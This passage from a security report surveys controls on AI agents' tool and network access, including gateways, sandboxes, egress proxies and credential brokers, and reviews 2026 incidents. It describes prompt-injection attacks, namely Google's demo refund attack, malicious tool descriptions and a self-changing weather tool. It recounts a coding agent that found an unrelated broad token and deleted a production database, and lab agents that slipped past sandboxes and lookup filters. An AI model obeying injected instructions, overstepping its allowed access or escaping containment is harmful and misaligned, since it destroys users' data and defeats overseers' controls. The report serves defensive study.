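*The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*, from the identity company Okta, describes an Agent Gateway that verifies the agent, controls which tools it can use, holds the credentials for those tools, and logs each call, including which agent and user were behind it. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* describes Google Cloud's own Agent Gateway as a checkpoint for calls to tools and to other agents.

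Okta's gateway mainly addresses credentials. In Okta's example, a developer puts GitHub and Slack tokens with broad access and no expiry date in an agent's configuration file. With the gateway, the agent holds only a short-lived token for Okta's own endpoint, and Okta obtains access to GitHub or Slack when a call needs it. A thief who copies the agent's token cannot use it to call GitHub directly.

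AgentCore's policies can read the user's name and role from the token, so Okta's claim that traditional gateways do not attribute calls to individual users does not apply to it. Okta's announcement describes control over which tools an agent may use but does not mention limits on their arguments, such as the size of a refund. Okta says its product, Agent Gateway, can sit on top of another gateway, so a company could use both. Okta was offering Agent Gateway only as a research release, so its claims describe a product still in testing.

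Google builds on its existing IAM system. Each agent gets its own SPIFFE identity, and administrators write IAM policies based on that identity and attributes of the MCP request. Google also has a control much like the permissions boundary, which sets the resources an agent can never reach, whatever its other permissions. Model Armor, Google's counterpart to Bedrock Guardrails, scans the traffic for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, so Google's gateway has a probabilistic part as well.

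When Google announced these features at its 2026 cloud conference, allow and deny policies for agent identities were generally available. The gateway's identity checks and the boundary were in preview, and policies that could require human approval for a sensitive action were still to come.

### AgentBound puts the tool server in a box

A gateway checks each request sent to a tool server but cannot monitor what the server's code then does. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Google Maps server whose malicious code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. The tool call looks normal and contains nothing that would make AgentCore refuse it.

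AgentBound limits the server instead. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. This works much like Android app permissions. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific folders, addresses and environment variables. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks access to everything else, so the Maps server could contact Google but not the attacker.

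Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular MCP servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers for review. The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9%, comes from this review, but 74% of the developers did not reply. The reported shares correspond to about 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, so that figure seems to be based on 21 clear answers. A second comparison, with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers, is more convincing. The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 capabilities. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a capability that the server needed, which is likely to break the server but gives an attacker no extra access.

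In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped those that needed access to a forbidden file, command or address. It blocked two servers that changed the address they contacted. It also stopped an attack in which a weather tool changed its own description after a few calls and instructed the agent to read a configuration file for API keys.

The container failed to stop attacks that stayed within the approved permissions. In one, a server that supposedly only told the time had a description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. The container did not block the transfer because it went to an approved service, though with the wrong recipient. AgentCore could stop this attack with a policy that lists the permitted recipients. An SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, also got through because the server legitimately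 needed database access.

The container added a few tenths of a second when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation after that. Because the delay is so small, an organization that runs its own MCP servers could reasonably use both kinds of check. However, AgentBound installs the server's package before it applies the network restrictions, so malicious code that runs during installation might be able to contact the attacker.

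### Google's $10,000 refund

In August 2026 Google published an open-source support agent that handles returns, along with an attack on it. In the attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, approve the transaction and run a Python script. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* explains that the script is meant to expose environment variables, which often contain keys.

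Google's design assumes that the model will sometimes obey, and it puts three protections outside it:

- A "Semantic Gateway" checks incoming messages and outgoing tool calls against fixed rules, including known jailbreak phrases and a limit on transactions.
- A sandbox runs any code the agent writes, with no network access and a five-second time limit.
- The agent signs every change to the database, and the database verifies the signature before it accepts the change.

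The gateway's transaction limit is the main defense against the fraudulent refund, because it blocks a $10,000 payment even if the attacker rewords the message to avoid known phrases. A signature would not stop the refund, because a manipulated agent signs it with its real key. Signatures address a different attack, in which someone edits the database directly and changes a recorded refund from $149 to $10,000. The altered record no longer matches its signature, so a later audit detects the change.

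The version that developers can run locally also simplifies the signature by using an HMAC. The same secret creates and verifies an HMAC signature, so any component that can check a signature could also forge one. For production deployments, Google recommends a key pair, with the private key kept in secure hardware.

Google built both the agent and the attack, and the demonstration does not measure how often the protections fail, so it is best read as a worked example of the design. Google also chose a refund amount that was easy to catch. With a fixed limit of $500, the attacker could still get a $499 refund on the same $149 order. To prevent that, some component has to look up the order's price, and the refund tool is the natural place because it already has access to the shop's records.

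### Permitted calls and other routes

A gateway cannot distinguish a good refund from a bad one if the policy allows both. The customer may be lying about a damaged parcel, or text written by a stranger may have persuaded the agent to refund the wrong order. Ten refunds of $450 may each pass even if the total is far too high, because the gateway checks each request separately. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends adding human approval for risky operations and limits on how often an agent can call a tool. Approval helps only if the person has time to look at the order, and AWS warns that people get tired when they approve too many requests.

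A gateway governs only the traffic sent through it. AWS says this about its own product, and it is also true of Okta's, which protects only the agents that a team has pointed at its endpoint. Built-in tools and shell scripts can still bypass a gateway, and preventing that requires controls on the network and on where keys are stored.

Installing a gateway doesn't remove old credentials. The developer in Okta's example can connect the agent to the new endpoint in a few minutes and leave the original GitHub token in the configuration file. Until somebody revokes that token, an agent with shell access can read the file and call GitHub directly, and the gateway won't log the call.

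## Controlling network routes and credentials, 2025–2026

An agent that bypasses the tool gateway needs a network route to the service and a credential that the service accepts. The GitHub token in the old configuration file is such a credential, and an ordinary laptop has a route to almost anywhere. Since October 2025, several companies have published designs that remove one or both. An egress proxy, a server that all of the agent's outbound traffic must pass through, controls the route. Credential injection adds the real key to a request after it has left the agent, so the agent never holds a key that GitHub would accept.

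Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model* that perfect checks on tool calls achieve nothing if the agent can still open its own connection to the internet. Child processes make this a practical problem. One approved shell command can start a build script, which starts a package manager, which runs code from a third-party package. Checks on tool calls cover only the shell command, because the later steps are not tool calls.

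### One way out of the sandbox

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, forces an agent's network traffic through a proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, it runs the agent in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that Linux gives to a group of processes. The only link out of the namespace leads to the proxy. Many programs use a proxy if an environment variable contains its address, but a program can ignore that variable. In OpenShell, a program that ignores it still can't reach anything but the proxy, and neither can any process it starts.

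Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code. Sandboxed commands have no internet connection, only a local channel to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each domain against a list and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic stresses that the sandbox must restrict files as well as the network, because an agent that could change any file on the machine could easily escape and regain network access.

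A sandbox's protection depends on what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default on a developer's own machine and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs shell commands without a sandbox. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and some settings let it do so without asking the user.

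These defaults suit a developer who wants fewer interruptions. An organization that treats the sandbox as a security boundary has to change them so that Claude Code exits when the sandbox can't start and never retries a command outside it. To cover the other tools too, the organization has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends moving agents off employees' laptops and giving each user a managed virtual machine for agent work. In the first phase, the company controls sign-in, blocks all outbound traffic except to listed services, and requires human approval for changes. The second phase adds OpenShell and a credential proxy inside the machine. The first phase is less precise, but its firewall sits outside the machine, so the firewall should still work if an attacker takes over everything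 inside.

### What the proxy can read

Suppose Dana's company keeps the code for its shop on GitHub, and her agent wants to comment on issue 88. The proxy could check the request at four levels:

| Level | What the proxy can read | A rule it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Address | An IP address and port 443 | Connect only to listed addresses |
| Domain name | `api.github.com` | Connect only to GitHub's API |
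| Method and path | `POST /repos/acme/shop/issues/88/comments` | Comment only on issue 88 |
| Body | `{"body": "Fixed in today's release."}` | Refuse text that contains a password |

Network rules for internet services work better with domain names than with IP addresses, because a large service changes its addresses and several websites may share one. A program that sends HTTPS traffic through a proxy first sends the proxy the name of the host to connect to, then encrypts the rest. The proxy can therefore approve a connection to `api.github.com` without being able to read the request. Claude Code's documentation describes its built-in proxy as working this way.

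OpenShell can also check which program opened the connection. It gets the program's location from the operating system and records a hash of its file the first time the program connects. If the file changes later in the session, the proxy refuses the connection. A policy could let `git` reach GitHub and refuse a Python script, but this check doesn't limit which `git` commands the agent can run.

*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a "limited" mode for OpenAI's coding agent that blocks POST, PUT and DELETE requests even to approved domains. But a proxy can see the method and path of an HTTPS request only if it decrypts the traffic. With decryption, NVIDIA explains, a policy can let an agent read from an API (GET) but not write to it (POST, PATCH or DELETE). A GET request also carries some data outward, so a read-only rule protects the service's records better than it protects the agent's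 secrets.

Some APIs specify the operation in the request body. GraphQL, a query language that many services accept, lets clients send both reads and deletions as POST requests to a single path. OpenShell can parse these requests and apply rules to the operations they contain. For MCP calls, a decrypting proxy can read the tool's name from the header that the protocol now requires.

Reading message bodies takes memory and can delay streamed responses, so many gateways stop reading at a size limit. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the gateway must then indicate to the security policy that the request is incomplete. Otherwise, the policy might approve a long message after checking only the beginning. To enforce a policy strictly, the gateway should refuse any request it cannot read in full.

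OpenShell's proxy blocks unlisted hosts by default, but it only logs violations of the method and path rules until an administrator switches it from `audit` to `enforce`. As with AgentCore's log-only mode, an administrator who forgets to make the switch may wrongly assume that those rules are blocking requests.

### What decryption costs

GitHub normally proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the user's computer trusts. To decrypt the traffic, a proxy presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub. The agent's program accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that signed it. OpenShell therefore creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and sets environment variables so that `curl`, `git`, Node and other programs trust it.

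The company must place a lot of trust in this proxy because it can read everything the agent sends, including private code and customer records. Anyone who obtained the certificate authority's signing key could impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. Using a separate temporary authority for each sandbox limits the damage from a stolen key to that sandbox, whereas a single authority for the whole company would expose every machine. The agent's programs also cannot check GitHub's certificate themselves, so they depend on the proxy to check it properly.

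Decryption also breaks some connections. Some services require the client to prove its identity with a certificate that the proxy does not have. Some programs accept only one specific certificate from a server, and others use protocols other than HTTP. OpenShell lets an administrator turn off decryption for such a service, but then the proxy cannot inspect requests to that service or inject credentials into them.

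A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can identify the domain but not the account, which is a problem when many customers share a domain. Docker, whose sandboxes also force agent traffic through a proxy, warns that allowing `github.com` gives the agent access to everything on it, including other users' content, and that data could leave the same way. If Dana's company decrypts the traffic, it can restrict the path to `/repos/acme/shop`. Otherwise, it has to rely on the credential to keep the agent within the company's repositories, and the agent may be able to read public repositories without one.

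### A GitHub comment without a GitHub key

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, describes three ways for a broker to mediate between an agent and a service's credentials:

- In Model A, the agent sends its request to a proxy, which adds the real credential and forwards the request.
- In Model B, the broker uses the real credential to obtain a short-lived, narrower token and gives that to the agent.
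- In Model C, the broker gives the agent the real long-lived credential and schedules its revocation. Hartman advises against this for anything new.

Hartman prefers Model B because it lets the agent call the service directly. Model A sends every call through a proxy, which adds a network hop, and all the agents stop if the proxy fails. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should start with Model A. Model B leaves a working credential in the agent's memory, and binding that credential to a private key helps only if the service checks the binding. Posta says GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most business software do not support such binding.

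The two disagree mainly about what services support. Hartman lists GitHub among the services that can issue short-lived tokens, because a GitHub App can get tokens limited to certain repositories. But those tokens belong to the app. A company that wants the agent to act with Dana's own permissions needs a token that Dana approved in her browser, and somebody has to store that token because GitHub will not issue one in exchange for her company login.

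Posta works on agentgateway, a gateway that follows Model A, and describes the enterprise version sold by Solo.io. Dana's comment on issue 88 would travel like this:

1. Dana connects her agent to the gateway and signs in with her company account. The agent receives a token that identifies her to the gateway.
2. The agent sends the tool call with this token. It has no GitHub token.
3. The gateway checks its policy to decide whether Dana's agent may make the call.
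4. The gateway asks a separate token service for the GitHub token stored under Dana's name. The first time, there isn't one, so the gateway returns an error with a link. Dana follows the link and approves the access on GitHub, which sends its tokens to the token service.
5. The agent tries again. The gateway replaces the token in the request with Dana's GitHub token and forwards the call to the MCP server, which calls GitHub.
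6. The reply comes back through the gateway without the GitHub token.

The header that carries the credential changes at the gateway:

```text
agent   → gateway      Authorization: Bearer <Dana's company token>
gateway → MCP server   Authorization: Bearer <Dana's GitHub token>
```

The agent still holds a credential, but one that works only at the gateway, where the policy applies. The MCP server receives the real token, so this arrangement protects Dana from a compromised agent but not from a malicious tool server. It also seems to fit poorly with MCP's rule that a server accept only tokens issued for it, unless GitHub runs the server.

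In OpenShell, a program that expects to send a key itself sends a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. If an API expects the key in the body of a request, an administrator has to turn on a separate setting, which works only for text.

Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code uses a dedicated proxy for `git`. Inside the sandbox, `git` uses a credential that works only at this proxy. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the contents of the request, for instance that the agent is pushing to the branch chosen for the session, before attaching the GitHub token. The proxy can therefore restrict the agent to one branch even if the token would permit changes to others.

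Credential injection protects the key but does not make the request safe. If the policy allows comments on issue 88, the gateway will attach Dana's token to a harmful comment too.

### Three layers that must agree

NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* requires three separate checks to pass before an agent can act. The network must allow the destination, the service must accept the credential, and the agent must have permission for that class of action. For source code, NVIDIA suggests letting agents search, read, create branches and draft patches, and requiring a person's review before they merge anything or write to a protected branch. Applied to Dana's agent, the layers work like this:

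| Request | Network reach | Credential | Action class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's code | Listed | Accepted | Allowed | Goes through |
| Merge a change into a protected branch | Listed | Accepted | Needs review | Waits for a person |
| Read a private repository closed to Dana | Listed | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Upload the code to an unknown website | Not listed | Not needed | Not allowed | Refused |

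The action classes come from a signed record for each piece of work. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* says this record lists the task, the resources, the tools, the duration and whether a person must review changes. The user or sponsor behind the agent can revoke the record. The agent therefore works with part of the user's authority and has none of its own.

Three layers give more protection than one only if they can fail separately. Silverlock argues that tool checks and network checks should be separate in this way, so that a bug in the harness does not open the network and a mistake in the network rules does not give access to a tool. Silverlock accepts that both checks will share a source of policy, which must refuse requests if it fails. In NVIDIA's second phase, OpenShell's proxy restricts destinations and handles credentials, so one serious bug in it could weaken two of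 the three layers. The firewall outside the virtual machine would still block unlisted destinations.

### Permission for a whole connection

Tool gateways and decrypting proxies need someone to write rules for each service's operations. HashiCorp's Boundary avoids much of this work by deciding only whether an agent may open a session with a particular server or database. The company's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* argues that gateways that inspect every tool call add complexity as agents do more.

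In a HashiCorp example, an agent investigated a failed web server. Boundary opened an SSH session (a remote command line) to the server under a temporary account and injected the credentials so that neither the agent nor its operator could read them. The agent found in the logs that someone had set the server's port to `not-a-number`. It used a second temporary account to query a database, which listed four affected customers with 2,915 users between them. The operator approved a fix, and the agent applied it through a third account because Boundary had already removed the first. Boundary recorded the sessions.

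An attacker who copied one of these accounts would have had little time to use it. The agent's permissions within a session were much looser. The agent investigated with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. Unless the server restricted what that account could run, the agent could have rewritten the file before the operator approved anything. The recording would have helped an investigator afterwards but would not have stopped the change.

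HashiCorp also says the workflow never exposed any credentials to the agent. During the investigation, though, the agent printed the web server's environment file. Developers often keep passwords in such files, but this one contained only a port and a message.

### Segments of the network

Network segmentation, which divides a company's network into parts and restricts which machines or programs can connect to each, requires even less knowledge of what the agent is doing. *How do I enforce least privilege access for AI agents?* (Treadwell, 2026) distinguishes what an agent's identity may request from where its traffic can go. In its example, an agent had permission to call two hospital applications, but its account also reached a file share in another part of the network. The agent's permissions were correct, but the network path to the file share had been left open. Treadwell is chief marketing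 officer of Elisity, which sells segmentation, and presents the example as a typical conversation with customers, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Older segmentation rules usually specify IP addresses, which works badly for agents because they often restart on another machine with a new address. Treadwell recommends attaching each rule to the workload's identity instead, and refusing every connection that no rule allows. This also restricts an agent that a developer started without telling anyone, since no rule allows its connections. A company could open a path for the length of a task and then close it. If it only lets the token expire, the path stays open and someone could use it with another stolen credential.

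Treadwell suggests watching an agent's traffic for a while and then allowing only the destinations it used. Such a list can later block legitimate work, as can an AWS policy built from past logs.

Segmentation works for protocols that an HTTP proxy can't parse, and it doesn't require decrypting traffic. But it allows or blocks a destination as a whole, so if an agent may connect to the payroll database, segmentation won't stop it from deleting a table. It is most useful for keeping an agent away from systems unrelated to its work.

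### Keeping the other routes closed

All of these designs assume that the agent has no other way to reach the service. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* sends all traffic between the agent's machine and the company's internal network through one broker, and states that its other guarantees depend on the agent having no path around that broker. Hartman applies the same requirement to credentials. The agent must have no network connection to the store of keys, no permission to read secrets from it, and no access to the files that hold them. The network should also block direct connections to any service that the broker handles, because a compromised agent could otherwise bypass the broker.

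Small exceptions to network rules can undo their protection. NVIDIA's OpenShell sends the agent's requests to a language model through an internal address and adds the provider's key outside the sandbox. If an administrator puts the provider's ordinary address on the list of allowed hosts, the agent can also reach the provider without this protection. NVIDIA advises against allowing that address.

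Deployments also have to control who can add a destination. Used alone, OpenShell can prompt an operator to approve an unlisted host, and the approval lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox. Secure Agent Workspace is stricter and does not let the user or the agent request such an approval while the agent is running. An administrator has to change the central list, which is slower but leads to fewer rushed decisions.

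Each part must also refuse requests when it fails. Hartman's broker issues no credentials if the policy service, the key store or the audit log is unavailable. If the service for human approval is down, low-risk requests continue and all others stop. If the Linux kernel doesn't support OpenShell's file restrictions, the sandbox by default starts anyway and logs a serious warning. An administrator can require it to stop instead.

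A company should still check for traffic that bypassed the broker. Hartman recommends comparing the broker's records with GitHub's log. If GitHub recorded a comment that the broker never handled, some other credential or route is in use. Hartman considers shared development machines especially hard to secure, because network rules are often impractical there and the agent may be able to read other programs' keys.

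### The store that holds every key

Credential injection moves the keys out of the agents and collects them in one place. Agentgateway's token service holds the GitHub and Slack tokens of everyone who uses it. Hartman rates the compromise of this component as critical, the highest level in his analysis, and cites LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many AI providers, as an example. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's published packages.

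Encryption protects a stolen copy of the database, but the token service has to decrypt tokens in order to use them. In the second part of the series on agentgateway, Posta (2026) asks how much an attacker could read after taking over this service. Each token has its own encryption key, and a master key encrypts those keys. The answer depends on where the master key is and who can approve its use:

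| Arrangement | What an attacker in the token service can read |
|---|---|
| Master key stored in the same cluster | Every token, offline and without leaving a record |
| Master key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which the token service may use freely | Every token while the attacker still has access, with a log entry for each |
| Master key in KMS, with a separate broker approving each use | Only tokens that current requests need |

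In the second arrangement, the master key never leaves KMS. The company can notice a burst of decryptions and withdraw the service's permission, though the attacker may finish decrypting first. Posta considers this enough for many companies if they set up alerts and plant decoy tokens that no legitimate request would use.

The third arrangement removes the token service's standing permission to decrypt. When Dana's agent calls GitHub, the broker checks her company token again, along with a single-use proof that the gateway has signed and that expires after about 30 seconds. The broker then gives the token service temporary permission to decrypt tokens that carry Dana's label, a code calculated from her identity. KMS compares this label with the one attached when the token service encrypted the token, so the token service can't use permission for Dana's token to decrypt Bob's. The token service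 can't grant itself permission, and the broker that grants it can't access the stored tokens.

An attacker would then have to control both components to read the whole store. One who controls only the token service could still copy each token when a real request unlocks it, and might collect the tokens of most active users over several days. Short-lived tokens would reduce the harm. The extra broker also adds delay and code to maintain. In October 2026, Posta acknowledged that this use of KMS permissions has a scaling problem.

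Better standards won't eliminate the need to store credentials. Cross App Access, which Okta promotes, still produces a token that some component must store for the next call. A July 2026 draft by Sweeney also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents, which instead receive tokens tied to particular operations and resources.

### Services that offer only broad keys

A proxy works best in front of a service that can enforce narrow permissions itself. Red Hat's *The last mile* gives this as the reason that S3, AWS's storage service, was the first target for the gateway it describes. The gateway works out which actions are allowed for both the user and the agent, and writes the result into an AWS session policy. If the user may read the finance and engineering folders but the agent may read only engineering, AWS issues credentials for engineering alone and refuses a request for a finance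 file even if the gateway forwards it by mistake.

Many services have nothing like a session policy and offer one key for the whole account. The proxy can still decrypt each request and allow only certain methods and paths, but it must parse each service's request format, and the service won't block requests that the proxy allows by mistake. For example, if a mailing service's key can both send newsletters and delete the subscriber list, a wrong path rule could let the agent delete the list. Keeping the key out of the agent doesn't reduce the key's permissions, and anyone who copied it from the proxy's store could use all of them until the company replaced the key.

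## What the incidents of 2026 showed

A key with broad permissions left in an old file is dangerous even without an attacker. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent found such a key on 24 April 2026 and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

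The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. He did not know that it worked for Railway's entire API.

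The agent then used `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, to send Railway one operation:

```text
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, and after the deletion PocketOS could no longer see the volume's backups either.

The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

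Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation, and can produce a convincing one whether or not it is true.

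Some people blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. The founder replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. Nobody had given the agent the token, but it ran on a machine where it could read the file containing the token, and Railway could not tell the agent's request from the founder's.

### Where the founder and Railway differ

Railway replied four days after the deletion with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its developer relations engineer, Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the request and that the API ran it immediately, but differ on the backups and the token.

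More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He believed the backups were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume, and he quoted its documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. According to him, the deletion had cascaded to the backups' records, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He says Railway has since recovered everything.

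Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say it took 30 minutes, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). They count from when they connected, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", based on the two companies' word. The early reports of permanent loss were wrong, but PocketOS still spent that Saturday without the data because only Railway could reach the backup it needed.

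Crane says every Railway token is effectively root, meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope, the whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token made account-wide tokens the easiest to get.

Both are partly right. The narrower tokens he lists differ in where they work, not in which operations they permit. OAuth, a separate system, offers finer permissions for outside applications, but his list has no "domains only" token. After the incident, customers were still asking for scoped keys in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

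### Five controls against one request

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | It was there and did not |
| Tool gateway | Only if the agent had no other route to Railway |
| Scoped key | Yes, if the scope excluded deletion or excluded production |
| Egress proxy | Only if it blocked Railway's API or read the request body |
| Confirmation by Railway | Yes, if the agent could not supply the confirmation |

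PocketOS had two sets of prompt rules, Cursor's own and the project's, and Crane says both failed. The rule that the agent quoted back to him forbade destructive `git` commands unless the user asked for them. It did not literally cover deleting a volume through an API, though a human colleague would have understood its point. A better-worded rule might have prevented this deletion, but Uppala's tests, in which models chose forbidden tools despite an explicit list of permitted ones, suggest that rewording would not have made the rule safe to rely on.

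A tool gateway would never have received the request, because the agent sent it from the shell. PocketOS would first have had to block the agent's direct connection to Railway. The gateway would then have needed the right policy. A policy that let the agent delete staging volumes but not production ones would have required the gateway to look up the volume in Railway's records, because neither the token nor the volume ID in the call (`3d2c42fb-...`) shows which environment the volume belongs to. A flat ban on `volumeDelete` would have blocked the call without a lookup.

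Railway had its own MCP server, which it promoted the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab says the server offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects, so that an agent can't "go rogue". These limits apply only to calls made through the server, so the old token on the disk would still have worked on the API.

A token that could change only domains would have prevented the deletion, even without safeguards in the agent, the harness or the network. Railway's existing project tokens might not have prevented it, because they don't limit which operations a token can perform. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its customers' domains, the token probably had to cover production, and so could presumably still have deleted a production volume. A project token would at least have protected the rest of the account.

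Scoping one key also does not limit the other keys on the machine. This agent started looking for a token because a credential had failed, much as the agents in Yang and colleagues' simulations turned to broader tools after an error. If the domain token had been refused, the agent might have stopped, or it might have looked in another file.

An egress proxy with a list of approved domains would probably have let the request through, since an agent working on a system hosted at Railway has a good reason to contact Railway. Rules about methods and paths would not have helped, because Railway's API uses GraphQL. To block the deletion, the proxy would have had to decrypt the request and find `volumeDelete` in the body. A proxy that injects credentials could have made the token from the file useless by replacing any token the agent sent with its own, but this would have saved the database only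 if the replacement had tighter limits than the original.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Of his suggestions, a text message to the founder's phone meets that test better than typing the volume's name, which an agent could do if the API accepted the name as a field. The text message would have reached somebody who could refuse. Requiring confirmation would make ordinary automation harder, though. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts have long relied on the API to run a command as soon as it arrives. Many of these scripts also run with nobody there to answer a message.

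Railway instead made its API keep deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. With this change, the API would still have accepted the agent's request, and PocketOS might still have been offline for a while, but its founder contacted Railway within ten minutes and could have undone the deletion. The delay protects data if somebody notices the deletion in time and the same token can't be used to purge the volume early, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking data such as a customer list.

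A service also has to decide which operations need the extra step. Abdelwahab says that Railway's own agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. In *Incident Report*, a user, murphycrews, claims that this agent misdiagnosed a fault, created an unneeded storage bucket, overwrote the working credentials and deployed the result without asking. The report is unverified, but a list of "destructive" operations can easily leave out changes such as overwriting a setting.

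PocketOS could have set up a sandbox or a proxy on its own. Only Railway could offer a token limited to domains or delay a deletion, and those two measures would have worked whichever route the agent took.

### Boundaries that failed at the laboratories

PocketOS had hardly any boundary outside the model. In three other cases, the AI companies had such boundaries, but their agents got past them.

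In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency: *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations were meant to keep the attacks inside the test, but they were misconfigured.

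On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on domain-name lookups meant to restrict its internet access, and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Enforcing a limit outside the model is therefore not enough. Each of these boundaries had a gap, and the people relying on it thought it had none. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation search for gaps much harder than an agent fixing a staging server does, so the first two cases are weak evidence of how often agents get past their boundaries in ordinary deployments. But they suggest that an organization should try to escape its own sandbox before trusting the configuration file.

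### Railway's store of customer keys

Between 20 and 21 October, six months after the PocketOS deletion, an attacker obtained and decrypted environment variables from at most 1.85% of Railway workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Developers who host applications on Railway use these variables to store passwords and API keys. The figure is an upper limit, not a count of confirmed victims, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*.

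The attacker first exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' applications and took a credential that those servers used. Railway had intended this credential only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. This exposed the records of other builds and led the attacker to a copy of Railway's source code. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the attacker then used the code to find a mistake in how Railway's deployment system granted identities, and through it reached a machine with a credential that could decrypt customer variables.

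The build credential had the same fault as the PocketOS token. Each was meant for one narrow job, but the systems that received it allowed much more because no component enforced the intended limit.

Posta's question about what an attacker could read applies directly to the Railway breach, although Railway is not an agent gateway. Railway had to decrypt the variables to run its customers' applications, much as a token service has to decrypt tokens. Within 26 hours of the first exploit, the attacker could read a great deal.

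According to iTnews, database logs recorded queries in which the attacker selected variables whose names matched AI providers' keys and favoured customers with many variables. Misuse of those keys is estimated at US$740,000. The attacker also took tokens for linked accounts, including GitHub accounts, from 1,852 users. Amazon and Google have begun refunding victims, OpenRouter has refused, and Railway has promised to cover losses that providers don't refund.

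Railway cancelled its own sessions and tokens on the evening of 21 October, but it could not cancel a key that a customer had obtained from an AI provider. Such a key worked until the customer or the provider revoked it.

Other thefts that month give an idea of the timing. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on two companies whose keys attackers had stolen through one of the affected platforms, as traced by the security firm Wiz. In both cases somebody tried the key within about 30 minutes. Heavy use came days later:

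| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use began | Fourth day | Seven days after the theft |
| Calls | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Average rate | About 7 per second | About 36 per second |
| Successful | About 90% | More than 1 million |

A credential that lasted 15 minutes would have expired before the first test, and one that lasted a day would have expired before the heavy use. This is a strong argument for short lifetimes, which would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the theft.

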